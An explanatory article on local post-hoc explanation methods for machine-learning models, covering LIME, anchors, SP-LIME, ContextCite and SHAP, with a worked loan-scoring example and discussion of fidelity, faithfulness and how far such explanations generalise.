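# Explaining one output by approximating the model, and how far such explanations generalise

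## What it means to explain one output with an approximation

A local post-hoc explanation is an account of why a machine-learning model gave one output for one input, produced by a separate method after the model has been trained. Most such methods approximate the model. Because the full model is too complex to read, they build a simpler object that agrees with it on that input, or on inputs close to it, and people read that instead. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, call these methods the most prominent way to explain an automated decision such as a refused loan, but argue that such explanations are too limited to analyse arbitrarily complex models reliably.

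### Models as functions

Here, a model is a function f that takes an input x and returns an output f(x). The input is a list of features, such as an applicant's income, the words of a review or the pixels of a photograph. The output might be a score, a class or, for a language model, a probability for each possible next word. Training sets the numbers inside the function, and there are usually many of them. In *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) trained a small neural network with 941 weights to predict law students' first-year grades from three features, while large language models have billions of weights.

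An invented loan model is small enough to write out in full:

score = 20 + 60·J·S − 10·D

J is 1 if the applicant has a steady job and 0 if not. S and D are defined the same way for savings and a past loan default. Ana has a job and savings and has never defaulted, so her input is (1, 1, 0) and she scores 80. Ben has none of the three, so his input is (0, 0, 0) and he scores 20. Because the formula multiplies J by S, a job raises the score only for someone with savings.

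| Applicant has | No past default | Past default |
|---|---|---|
| Job and savings | 80 (Ana) | 70 |
| Savings only | 20 | 10 |
| Job only | 20 | 10 |
| Neither | 20 (Ben) | 10 |

Anyone can check these eight cases by hand, but a model with a hundred yes-or-no features has more than 10³⁰ possible inputs, too many to list in a table. People call a model a black box when they can see its outputs but cannot directly see how it produces them. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, says this can happen because the function is too complicated for any human to comprehend or because its owner keeps it secret.

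A global explanation describes how a model behaves as a whole, while a local explanation accounts for one output on one input. Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025), in *Managing explanations*, a Bank for International Settlements paper, observe that the two serve different people. Developers, validators and regulators mostly want to know how the model works overall, but a customer whose credit application failed wants to know why that application failed.

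Instead of explaining a model afterwards, one can use a model that people can read by design, such as a short list of rules or a small decision tree. Rudin argues for this wherever the stakes are high. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use in bail and parole decisions to predict whether a person will be arrested again. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors, but Rudin reports that a three-rule model based only on age and number of past crimes predicts equally well. The argument is strongest for tables of meaningful features like these. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, point out that a readable model with five to ten features is unsuitable for text. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, treat "inherently interpretable" as a claim that needs testing like any other. Their example is attention, the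 weights by which a language model draws on different words of its input. Some researchers took these weights for a built-in explanation, but later work cast doubt on this.

### A simpler object in the model's place

A simple model is its own best explanation, as Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, put it. For a complex one they propose a separate explanation model, which they define as "any interpretable approximation of the original model". The more common name is surrogate. If g is the surrogate and x is the input in question, a local method asks only that g(z) ≈ f(z) when z is close to x. The form of the simpler object differs from method to method:

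- LIME fits a linear model, a weighted sum of a few features, to the model's outputs on altered copies of the input.
- Anchors are if-then rules: as long as the rule's conditions hold, the output nearly always stays the same.
- SHAP divides the credit for an output among the features, starting from a baseline such as the model's average output.
- A replacement model is a rewritten copy of a language model, with more readable components in place of some of the originals.

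Counterfactual explanations are also local, but they don't approximate the model. Each one gives the smallest change to the input that would flip the output. Wachter and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant with an income of £30,000 who is told that the bank would have made the loan at £45,000. The applicant doesn't need to understand how the model works internally, but someone has to decide how to measure "smallest" when the features are as different as income and age.

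Wachter and colleagues describe a three-way trade-off for surrogates between the quality of the approximation, how easy it is to understand, and the size of the domain on which it is valid. In the loan model, S is always 1 for applicants with savings, so J·S equals J and a plain sum of terms reproduces their scores exactly. No plain sum can do this for all eight kinds of applicant. An explanation that covers everybody must either accept errors or include the product, which makes it the original formula again. An explanation's region of validity is the set of inputs on which it remains true of the model. If a letter gave Ana only the plain sum, she could not tell from it that the explanation holds only for applicants with savings.

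### Origins

Engineers also build surrogates, but to save time rather than to produce a model that people can read. Simulating the airflow around a wing can take hours or days for each shape, so they simulate a limited number of shapes, fit a formula that is quick to compute to the results, and use it to search for better shapes.

In the 1990s, several researchers tried to extract readable rules from trained neural networks. Craven and Shavlik's *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks* presented TREPAN, an algorithm that needs no access to the network's internals. It generates inputs that resemble the training data, records the class the network assigns to each, and grows a decision tree from the results. The tree is a global surrogate because it imitates the network on all inputs. Craven and Shavlik measured the tree's accuracy, the share of test cases it classifies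 correctly, and its fidelity, the share on which it gives the same class as the network, whether or not that class is correct. On heart-disease records, accuracy was 81.8% and fidelity was 94.1%. Over four tasks, fidelity ranged from 85.7% to 95.9%. Fidelity was already an established measure. *Am I Building a White Box Agent or Interpreting a Black Box* traces it to an influential 1995 framework by Andrews and colleagues, who made it one of four criteria for judging extracted rules.

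LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced in 2016, approximates a model near one input, which they considered much more feasible than approximating it everywhere. They cite work from 2010 that had already explained single predictions with gradients (rates of change of the output) and with game theory. In 2017, Lundberg and Lee introduced SHAP and showed that six existing methods, including LIME, use the same form of surrogate. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues applied the approach to the internals of language models with the replacement model.

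### Fidelity and faithfulness

A surrogate can match a model's outputs and still misdescribe how the model computes them. Fidelity measures only how closely the outputs match on a stated set of inputs. Faithfulness is a stricter standard that requires the explanation to describe the model's actual computation.

Rudin illustrates the gap with models that predict rearrest. Most of them use age and criminal history but do not explicitly use race. Both features correlate with race, so a surrogate could reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that a person will be arrested because they are black. The rule would have high fidelity but would give a false account of the model's computation. In Rudin's view, the news organisation ProPublica made roughly this mistake when it fitted a linear model that included race to the scores from COMPAS and concluded that COMPAS itself depended on race.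 Ameisen and colleagues correct their own replacement model so that its outputs match the original's exactly on one prompt, but they warn that the two models may still use different mechanisms. They compare the corrected model to a Taylor approximation, a simple formula that agrees with a curve near one point and diverges further away.

Rudin goes further and argues that explanations of black boxes "must be wrong", because a completely faithful explanation would equal the original model and make the original unnecessary. A surrogate that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong the other 10%, and a reader with one explanation cannot tell whether it is one of the wrong ones. This argument is strongest against surrogates for a whole model. A local surrogate can be exact within its region of validity without reproducing the whole model, as the plain sum is for loan applicants with savings.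 However, it is hard to know where that region lies, since no formula is available to determine it for a real black box.

Jacovi and Goldberg start from the same premise, that an approximation loses information and will therefore diverge from the model somewhere, but they draw a different conclusion. Since anyone can find a counterexample to any method, they think it is unproductive to keep proving that methods are imperfect, and ask researchers to measure how faithful a method is and under what conditions. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still describes explanations as simplified and potentially imprecise approximations of a model's internal workings.

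Sun separates faithfulness from plausibility and utility, which both depend on people. An explanation is plausible if it seems coherent and understandable to them, and useful if it helps them reach their goal. It can be either without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would trust the highlights that looked sensible, reject those that didn't, and make better decisions, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answer.

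### What "does it generalise?" can mean

In machine learning, generalisation usually means that a model performs well on new data. An explanation can accurately describe a model that does not generalise. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts by whether they were about Christianity or atheism. It was correct on 94% of held-out posts from the same collection, but on only 57.3% of new web pages about the same subjects. An explanation of a single prediction highlighted words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, and 99% of those were in the atheism class.

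When people ask whether an explanation generalises, they may have any of three questions in mind:

- Does the explanation hold for similar inputs?
- Does it hold for the population, or for the model as a whole?
- Does the method work on other models, other data and for other purposes?

It is hard to judge which applicants are similar enough to Ana for an explanation of her score to apply to them, because distance alone does not determine this. An account of what a steady job does for Ana's score carries over unchanged to an applicant who differs from her only in having a past default, but it fails for one who differs only in having no savings. Wachter and colleagues warn that a local approximation may be "arbitrarily bad for different inputs". Jacovi and Goldberg propose measuring faithfulness separately for different regions of the input space, so that people could use a method where it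 works even if it fails elsewhere.

A local explanation is not enough to support claims about a population. Ribeiro and colleagues state that local fidelity does not imply global fidelity, because features that matter for one input may not matter overall, and vice versa. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list the inability to generalise to a broader population or data set among the known limitations of these techniques. An explanation that holds for applicants with savings, for example, describes most of a bank's customers only if most of them have savings. A single explanation can still reveal bias in an individual case. Wachter and colleagues note that if the smallest change that alters a decision includes a change of race, then the treatment of that person depended on race. But a counterfactual that leaves race unchanged is not evidence that race was irrelevant, so a single explanation cannot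 rule out bias. Wachter and colleagues expect large-scale statistical analysis to be a better tool for systematic biases.

Whether a method transfers to other models depends partly on what it needs to run. Ribeiro and colleagues designed LIME to be model-agnostic, which means that it treats every model as a black box and can produce an explanation for any of them, though not necessarily a faithful one. Jacovi and Goldberg suggest that the same method might be faithful enough for judging the sentiment of film reviews but not for answering questions. Whether an explanation is adequate also depends on its purpose. Wachter and colleagues considered the usefulness of local approximations unclear outside debugging by expert programmers. Günther and colleagues similarly think unsound explanations may be no great problem in exploring data or debugging code, but see a challenge in legal and safety-critical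 settings, where recipients expect an explanation to be reliable.

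## Fitting a simple model around one input: LIME and anchors

LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) needs only a model's outputs, so the same program can explain a neural network, a random forest (a model that averages many decision trees) or a bank's secret scoring formula.

### The LIME procedure

The procedure has five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognise, each of which can be on or off. In a review the parts are words, in a photograph they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels, and in a table they are ranges of values, such as an age between 28 and 37. The model itself may use something less readable, such as long lists of numbers that stand for words.
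2. Make perturbations by switching off random parts. For the sentence "I hate this movie", a 2016 blog post titled *LIME* gives "I hate movie" and "I movie" as examples. In a photograph, the program greys out patches.
3. Run the model on every perturbation and record the output, such as the probability that the review is negative.
4. Give each perturbation a weight, which is larger the more closely it resembles the original.
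5. Fit a weighted sum of a few parts to the recorded outputs. The numbers in this sum are the explanation.

Ribeiro and colleagues write the whole procedure as one optimisation problem:

ξ(x) = argmin over g in G of L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

Here f is the model, x is the input and ξ(x) is the explanation. G is the set of surrogates that the user allows, and g is one of them. The function πₓ gives each perturbation its weight, L measures how badly g matches f on the weighted perturbations, and Ω measures how complicated g is. "Argmin" picks the surrogate for which the total is smallest. In the version that Ribeiro and colleagues built, the first two functions are:

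πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

D is a distance between the original x and the perturbation z, and z′ is the list of parts that are on in z. The width σ controls how fast the weights fall with distance, so it sets the size of the neighbourhood. Ω caps the surrogate at K parts by being zero up to that limit and infinite above it. Finding the best K parts exactly would take too long, so the program selects them with the Lasso, a form of regression that pushes most coefficients to zero, and then fits the final coefficients by least squares.

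The coefficients predict how the output changes when parts of the input are removed, so anyone can check them by removing those parts. The blog post does this for a newsgroup message that a random forest assigned to atheism with a probability of 0.57. LIME gave the header words "Host" and "NNTP" coefficients of 0.14 and 0.12. Without those words the surrogate predicts 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the forest's output fell to about that level. In a larger check, Ribeiro and colleagues trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any review, so they knew which words mattered. On average, LIME's explanations recovered more than 90% of these words. This is good evidence that LIME finds the relevant features of simple models, but the check did not test the size of the coefficients.

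The user has to choose the parts, what replaces a part that is switched off, the number of perturbations, the distance, the width, the type of surrogate and the cap K. The number of perturbations mostly affects computing time. In 2016, a laptop needed under three seconds to explain a prediction from a random forest of 1,000 trees with 5,000 perturbations, and about ten minutes to explain how Google's Inception network classified one photograph. The other choices affect what an explanation can express. Ribeiro and colleagues describe a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as retro. Switching patches on and off cannot explain its output, because the model responds to the colour of the whole picture. They also warn that a model may curve so sharply near the input that no weighted sum fits it, and suggest showing users how well the surrogate matched the model on the perturbations.

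### Ana's surrogate

The loan formula, 20 + 60·J·S − 10·D, is small enough to work through by hand for Ana, who has a job and savings, has never defaulted and scores 80. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the surrogate use J, S and D directly, with no cap on its length, and let the perturbations be all eight kinds of applicant. Each feature that differs from Ana's halves a perturbation's weight. Ana herself has weight 1, an applicant who differs from her only in having no job has weight 1/2, and Ben, who has neither job nor savings, has weight 1/4. Weighted least squares then gives:

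score ≈ −6.7 + 40J + 40S − 10D

The surrogate's coefficient of 40 for having a job is a weighted average. A job adds 60 points for applicants with savings and nothing for those without, and applicants with savings account for two-thirds of the total weight. If all eight cases counted equally, applicants with savings would account for half the weight and the coefficient would be 30. As the neighbourhood shrinks around Ana, nearly all the weight goes to applicants with savings, and the coefficient approaches 60.

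| Weight factor for each changed feature | Surrogate | Ana (true score 80) | Job only (true score 20) | Ben (true score 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (all cases equal) | 5 + 30J + 30S − 10D | 65 | 35 | 5 |
| 1/2 | −6.7 + 40J + 40S − 10D | 73.3 | 33.3 | −6.7 |
| Close to 0 | −40 + 60J + 60S − 10D | 80 | 20 | −40 |

Each of these surrogates is the best possible weighted sum for its own neighbourhood, yet they assign three different values to Ana's job. The value of 40 is wrong for every individual applicant, because a job always adds either 60 points or none.

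Ana's first surrogate, with the coefficient of 40, predicts a score of −6.7 for Ben, whose true score is 20. It also implies that a job would add 40 points to his score, when it would add nothing. Narrowing the neighbourhood makes the surrogate more accurate for Ana but less accurate for Ben, whose predicted score drops to −40. Only the coefficient for a past default applies to both Ana and Ben, because a default lowers every applicant's score by ten points.

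### Gradients and the width of the neighbourhood

When a model's output varies smoothly with its inputs, a surrogate fitted on the original features approaches the gradient as the neighbourhood shrinks. The gradient lists the partial derivatives, which are the rates at which the output changes when one feature changes slightly and the others stay fixed. If J and S could take any value between 0 and 1, the loan score would change with J at a rate of 60·S, which is 60 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

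A gradient explanation has no width to choose, but it describes only very small changes. A single decision tree's output stays constant and then jumps, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere, even for features that decide the outcome. For a photograph, a gradient gives a separate number for every pixel, usually shown as an image called a saliency map. LIME's patches are easier to read because there are far fewer of them.

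In *Explaining the Explainer*, Garreau and von Luxburg (2020) derived exact formulas for the coefficients of a slightly modified version of LIME for tables, when the model being explained is a weighted sum. Features that the model ignores get a coefficient of zero, apart from sampling noise, and the others get coefficients proportional to their partial derivatives. But the constant of proportionality differs from feature to feature and depends on the width. In one experiment, the model was f(x) = 10x₁ − 10x₂ and ignored eight other features. The first two features matter equally, but with a width of 1 their coefficients were about 11.4 and −4.1. With a width of 0.53, the second feature's coefficient was zero, so it disappeared from the explanation.

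The feature disappears because of how LIME handles tabular data. LIME cuts each feature's range into bins and compares the model's outputs for perturbations inside the input's bin with those outside it. The weights pull the centre of the perturbations towards the input, and the width determines how far. At a width of 0.53, the centre for the second feature lay exactly in the middle of the bin. The feature therefore had the same average value inside the bin as outside, so the comparison showed no difference.

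*Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) analyses the standard LIME program for tabular data. By default, the program divides each feature into four bins, each holding a quarter of the training data. To make a perturbation, it picks a bin at random for every feature and then draws a value from that bin. Because it draws each feature separately, the perturbations lose any correlation between features, so a perturbed loan applicant could be 20 years old with 30 years of employment.

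In this version, the number of bins can hide a feature of a linear model, though the width alone cannot. Garreau and von Luxburg spread training data evenly between −10 and 10 and explained an input near the centre. With four bins the coefficients were clearly nonzero, but with five they were all close to zero, because the average value in the middle bin equals the average of the others. For more complex models the width also matters. On a model trained on wine data, one coefficient changed sign as the width grew, so the same feature could appear to raise or lower the prediction.

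The bins also limit how local an explanation can be. Inputs that fall in the same bins get the same explanation, apart from sampling noise. Two nearly identical inputs can get very different explanations if a bin boundary separates them. As the kernel width shrinks, the coefficients go to zero instead of approaching the gradient, because almost all the weight falls on samples in the same bins as the input, leaving little to compare them with.

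For this reason, Garreau and von Luxburg recommend a large width and consider the default satisfactory. Under their formula, at the default width, a perturbation that falls in a different bin from the input on every feature still has about half the weight of one that matches on every feature. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, object that a width this large is not truly local. Both positions are reasonable, because a wide neighbourhood avoids vanishing coefficients but mixes the model's behaviour near the input with its behaviour far away.

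### Surrogates that fit more closely

HF-LIME, a method from Shrestha and colleagues, changes both the sampling and the surrogate. It draws perturbations from a ball around the input instead of drawing them from everywhere and giving distant ones less weight. It then fits a piecewise linear function, whose slope can change at certain values of a feature. If income raised a loan score only up to £40,000, this surrogate could show the bend, whereas a straight line would average over it.

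They tested the method on five tabular data sets, with three types of model and six widths, and measured the error on 50,000 new perturbations around each input. On average, the error was 64.8% lower than LIME's and 32% lower than that of LEMON, an earlier method that samples in the same way but keeps a linear surrogate. LEMON's error was 47% lower than LIME's, so better sampling accounts for most of the gain over LIME. The piecewise surrogate was not always more accurate than the linear one. For a neural network trained on breast-cancer data, at LIME's default width, HF-LIME had a typical error of 0.287 in the predicted probability, which is large on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.228 for LEMON and 0.985 for LIME.

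Other researchers use small decision trees as local surrogates. *REASONX* (State, Ruggieri and Turini, 2026) presents a tool that answers questions about such a tree, including questions about inputs the user specifies only in part. In the introductory example, a tree uses a room's temperature and the warmth added by a heater to predict whether a cup of water is liquid. Given only a room temperature of −10 °C, the tool answers that the water is liquid if the heater adds between 10 and 110 degrees. The answers are exact for the tree but apply to the original model only as far as the two agree, so State and colleagues call the tool model-agnostic only on condition that the tree's fidelity is high.

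### Anchors

Even a better-fitting surrogate does not show where it stops being valid. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2018) illustrate this in *Anchors* with a model that classifies reviews by sentiment. The word "not" counts towards a positive classification in "not bad", and someone who reads that explanation may wrongly expect "not" to have the same effect in "not good".

Their alternative is a rule, such as "if the sentence contains 'not' and 'bad', the model predicts positive". A rule A qualifies as an anchor for an input x if x satisfies it and the model nearly always gives the same output as for x whenever the rule holds. Two numbers describe it:

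precision(A) = P(f(z) = f(x), given that z satisfies A)

coverage(A) = P(z satisfies A)

In both, z is a random perturbation. The aim is to find the rule with the highest coverage among those with a precision of at least τ, a threshold Ribeiro and colleagues set at 0.95. Precision measures how reliable the rule is, and the rule's conditions define where it applies.

The search begins with a rule that has no conditions and adds one condition at a time, keeping the ten most precise candidates at each round. It can only estimate precision from samples, so it spends most of its queries on candidates that are hard to tell apart. It accepts a rule once the precision reaches the threshold with 95% confidence. Coverage can take a lot of computation for text, so according to *Understanding Post-hoc Explainers* (2023), the standard software looks for the shortest rule, since short rules tend to cover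 more. *MAnchors* (2025) speeds up the search by storing and reusing rules.

Anchors need a decision instead of a score, so suppose the bank approves everyone who scores at least 50. Ana's anchor is "if the applicant has a job and savings, approve". If the eight kinds of applicant are equally likely, its precision is 100% and its coverage is 25%. One anchor for Ben is "if the applicant has no job, decline". Its precision is 100% and its coverage is 50%. Ben can see from Ana's rule that it does not apply to him, but her LIME surrogate gives no such indication. Neither rule shows that a past default lowers the score by ten points, because this never changes the decision.

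Both numbers depend on how the program draws its perturbations. If only one perturbed applicant in fifty had both a job and savings, "decline everyone" would be correct 98% of the time, and Ben's anchor would need no conditions. *Comparing Feature Importance and Rule Extraction for Interpretability on Text Data* (2022) points out that when perturbing text, LIME removes every occurrence of a word together, while the anchors program treats each occurrence separately. For photographs, Ribeiro and colleagues kept the patches named in the rule and laid another picture over the rest. They call the results quite unrealistic, so a precision of 95% on such images may not hold for ordinary photographs.

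The anchor rules for tabular data were tested on real records that the search had not used. Across three data sets and three types of model, average precision ranged from 93.4% to 99.7%, falling below the 95% target in two of the nine combinations. A simulated user who applied LIME's surrogates to every record was right only 66% to 81% of the time. The anchors achieved their higher precision by applying to few records, on average between 1.1% and 28.6% of them per rule.

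Ribeiro and colleagues then simulated a second LIME user, who predicted only when the surrogate's output probability was above a cut-off. They tuned the cut-off on the test records until this user was as precise as the anchors, and neither method consistently covered more records. LIME's surrogates therefore also had reliable regions, but a real user could not have found them, because the right cut-off varied from 67% to 91% and finding it required the answers for the test records.

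Anchors have exposed odd behaviour in individual models. For one photograph of a dog, the anchor for a question-answering system was the single word "What", and the system answered "dog" even to "What floor is featured in this picture?" For a model that predicts whether released prisoners will be rearrested, one anchor included being male and black, and Ribeiro and colleagues concluded that the model would be unfair if courts used it in bail decisions.

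The rules are least useful for borderline cases. For one person in a census data set, the model predicted a 57% chance of earning more than $50,000, and the anchor needed nine conditions, including country, race, age and occupation. A reader could learn from this anchor that almost any change would flip the prediction, but it applied to hardly anyone else. Two anchors with opposite predictions can also apply to the same new input. Ribeiro and colleagues consider this unlikely and suggest raising the precision threshold if it happens.

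### Choosing examples to represent the whole model

Someone who wants to judge a whole model could read several explanations instead of one. SP-LIME, which Ribeiro and colleagues introduced together with LIME, chooses a varied set for them. It first runs LIME on every input in a data set, which can be expensive, as *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021) notes. It then gives each feature j an importance:

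Iⱼ = √(Σᵢ |wᵢⱼ|)

where wᵢⱼ is the coefficient of feature j in the explanation of input i. The score of a set of explanations is the total importance of all features that appear in at least one of them. The program starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the explanation that raises the score most, until it reaches the number that the user is willing to read.

This strategy guarantees a score of at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score that any set of the same size could reach. However, the score only counts the features that a reader has seen and ignores what those features do. In the loan example, Ben's surrogate, fitted around him in the same way as Ana's, is 13.3 + 20J + 20S − 10D. It would add nothing to the score because Ana's surrogate already contains J, S and D. SP-LIME could therefore show Ana's explanation alone, and the reader would not learn that a job has a different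 effect for other applicants. A feature that matters for only a few inputs also adds little to the score, so a small set can easily leave it out, which is a serious problem for anyone looking for bias against a small group. The selection also does not correct surrogates that fit badly.

The selection is more informative with anchors, because its score is the share of inputs to which at least one rule applies. For a model trained on the rearrest data, a single anchor covered 4.8% of the records on average, while ten well-chosen anchors covered about half. The reader can also tell which records remain unexplained, because no rule applies to them.

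### The same recipe for language models

*ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) uses a linear surrogate to find which passages in a set of documents led a language model to its answer. It deletes random sets of passages, usually single sentences, and computes the probability that the model would produce the original answer word for word from each shortened text. It converts each probability p to log(p / (1 − p)), which suits a weighted sum better because it isn't confined between 0 and 1. It then fits a sparse linear model to these values with the Lasso and uses each passage's coefficient as the measure of its contribution to the answer.

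In one example, the open model Llama-3-8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a text of 98 sentences. ContextCite needed just 32 shortened versions of the text because only two sentences mattered much. The effect of removing both was about the sum of the effects of removing each alone, so a weighted sum fitted well.

LIME gives more weight to texts closer to the original, whereas ContextCite weights all texts equally. Every subset of sentences is equally likely, so on average half of the text is missing. The surrogate is local in that it concerns one prompt and one answer, but its neighbourhood includes heavily cut versions of that prompt. This helps when a text repeats itself. Suppose two sentences state the same fact and the model needs only one. Deleting either alone changes nothing, so a method that removes one sentence at a time would score both zero. Many of ContextCite's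 shortened texts lack both sentences, so the fit divides the credit between them.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three data sets, with two small language models. They measured how far the answer's probability fell when they removed the highest-scoring sentences, and how well the coefficients predicted the effect of random deletions. Using 32 shortened texts, ContextCite matched or outperformed scores based on attention, gradients, similarity of meaning and the removal of single sentences. Attention came close on one model but did poorly on the other, though the two were of the same kind. When they hid malicious instructions in the text, ContextCite ranked them as the most influential passage more than 95% of the time. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (Dehghani, 2025) applies a similar procedure to the individual words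 of a prompt.

A sentence with a high coefficient led the model to its answer, but it may not support that answer. If the model produces a false statement because it misinterprets a sentence, that sentence should still score highly. Cohen-Wang and colleagues see this as useful for checking answers, because a reader can look at the passage the model used and judge whether the answer follows from it.

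### Responses to changes, and the computation behind them

LIME, anchors and ContextCite use only a model's outputs, so two models with identical outputs get identical explanations, apart from sampling noise. Suppose the bank replaces its formula with a program that looks up each applicant's score in a list of eight. The new program never multiplies J by S, but Ana's surrogate is still −6.7 + 40J + 40S − 10D and her anchor still requires a job and savings. Both explanations correctly describe how the result changes with the input, within their neighbourhoods, but neither shows whether the bank uses the formula or the list. Gradients are also identical for two formulas that agree everywhere near the input.

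*What does LIME really see in images?* (2021) derives what LIME's coefficients mean for photographs. In a wide neighbourhood, a patch gets a large positive coefficient if the model's output is much higher when the patch is visible. Ribeiro and colleagues used LIME on a photograph of an acoustic guitar that the Inception network had labelled as electric, and LIME highlighted the fretboard. The error is understandable, because the fretboard looks much the same on both instruments. The explanation shows that the "electric guitar" score depends on that part of the picture, but not whether the network responded to the strings, the frets or the colour of the wood, or how it combined them.

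## Dividing one output among its inputs: Shapley values and SHAP

The coefficients in a LIME explanation need not add up to the output they explain. Ana's surrogate, for example, predicted a score of 73.3 when her true score was 80. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) starts from a baseline, such as the average applicant's score, and divides the whole difference between the baseline and the output among the features. The baseline and the features' shares must therefore add up exactly to the output.

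### The Shapley value

The rule for dividing the difference comes from game theory. Lloyd Shapley published it in 1953 as a way to share what a group of players earns together. Suppose the players join the group one at a time, and credit each player with the rise in the group's earnings at that moment. The amount depends on who has already joined, so take the average over all possible orders. In symbols, player i's share is:

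φᵢ = Σ [|T|! · (n − |T| − 1)! / n!] · [v(T ∪ {i}) − v(T)]

The sum runs over every group T that does not include i. There are n players, |T| is the number of players in T, and v(T) is what T earns without the others. The first bracket is the fraction of orderings of the players in which exactly the members of T come before i. The second bracket is how much i adds to T's earnings by joining.

When Shapley values are used to explain a prediction, the players are the features, and v(T) is the model's output when it receives only the features in T. Most models cannot run with features missing, so one early method trained a new model for every subset of the features. SHAP keeps the original model and replaces the missing features with values from the baseline, which can be a single input or a population to average over.

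Lundberg and Lee consider all explanations that consist of a starting value plus one number per feature, and ask for three properties:

- Local accuracy: the starting value and the contributions add up to the model's output.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input gets zero.
- Consistency: if the model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before, whatever other features are present, its contribution does not fall.

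Building on a 1985 proof in game theory, they show that only Shapley values have all three. Any other explanation of this form, including LIME with its usual weights, violates local accuracy or consistency. But the proof applies only after someone has defined v(T), and there are several ways to fill in a missing feature. According to *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), Sundararajan and Najmi catalogued four quantities that are all called Shapley values for a prediction.

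### Ana's score against two baselines

For the loan formula, 20 + 60·J·S − 10·D, we use Ben as the baseline. He has no job, savings or past default and scores 20. We then change his record to Ana's one feature at a time. If the job comes first, it adds nothing because Ben has no savings, and the savings then add 60. If the savings come first, they add nothing and the job then adds 60. Averaging over the orders with equal weight gives job and savings 30 each. Past default gets 0 because neither applicant has defaulted.

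Now suppose the baseline is an average over a population in which half the applicants have each feature, independently of the others. The average score is 20 + 15 − 5 = 30. If the job comes first, it raises the expected score by 15, because only half of the applicants have savings. If it comes after the savings, it adds 30. The job gets the average of these two increases, 22.5, and the savings get the same. Ana's clean record gets 5, because past defaults lower the average score by 5.

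| | Against Ben | Against the average applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline score | 20 | 30 |
| Job | +30 | +22.5 |
| Savings | +30 | +22.5 |
| No past default | 0 | +5 |
| Ana's score | 80 | 80 |

Both columns are correct. The first explains why Ana scores higher than Ben, and the second why she scores higher than the average applicant. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, point out that we can sensibly ask how far a feature is responsible for an output only after we specify what the input should be instead.

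When the baseline is an average, the explanation also depends on who else applies. If nine in ten applicants had a job, Ana's job would get 4.5 points and her savings 28.5, although the formula treats the two identically. Janzing and colleagues think this is reasonable, because a value close to the average does little to explain why an output is far from the average.

Neither column shows that a job adds nothing to the score without savings. If the bank used the formula 20 + 30·J + 30·S − 10·D, Ana would have the same score and the same contributions against Ben, but an applicant with only a job would score 50 instead of 20. Likewise, the formula −10 + 45·J + 45·S − 10·D would reproduce the second column. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP values never narrow down the model's predictions for other inputs when the model is a decision tree of unlimited depth, though they do for shallow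 trees.

Ben's explanation could mislead him, because it gives his lack of a job −7.5 points relative to the average applicant, yet his score would stay at 20 if he found one. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) shows that this kind of problem can occur even when Shapley values are computed exactly and the features are independent. In the paper's example, one feature decides which of two formulas the model applies. Features that appear only in the second formula can receive credit for an output that came from the first, because the Shapley average includes cases in which the deciding feature is still unknown. Positive and negative contributions can also cancel, so a feature that influences the output may receive zero.

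Amoukou and Brunel regard this as a basic flaw in a local explanation. That seems right if the reader wants to know what would change the output. It is less clearly a flaw if the reader wants to know why Ben scores below average, since any comparison with a population depends on how the model scores the rest of it.

### KernelSHAP and TreeSHAP

The Shapley formula needs the model's output for every subset of the features, and n features have 2ⁿ subsets, which is about a million for 20 features. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (2022) describes exact computation as NP-hard, which means nobody knows a method that is fast for every model. Linear models are an exception. If the features are independent, each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the feature's value and its average, so Ana's clean record contributes −10 × (0 − 0.5) = 5.

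For other models, Lundberg and Lee proposed KernelSHAP, which reaches Shapley values through LIME's procedure. A feature is on when it has the input's value and off when it has the baseline's. What sets it apart is the weighting. A perturbation with k of the n features on has the weight:

π = (n − 1) / [C(n, k) · k · (n − k)]

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k features out of n. The weight is infinite when all features are on or all are off, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at the input and at the baseline. With ten features, a perturbation with one feature on has 70 times the weight of one with five on.

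KernelSHAP therefore fits a local surrogate, but its neighbourhood is unusual. LIME's weights fall with distance from the input, whereas the Shapley weights are symmetric, so a perturbation that keeps only one of Ana's features counts as much as one that changes only one. When Ana is compared with Ben, her surrogate for applicants with no past default is 20 + 30·J + 30·S, which is exact for Ana and Ben but 30 points too high for anyone who has only a job or only savings. The LIME surrogate with equal weights had the same two coefficients but started from 5 instead of 20, so it was wrong by 15 points for all these applicants.

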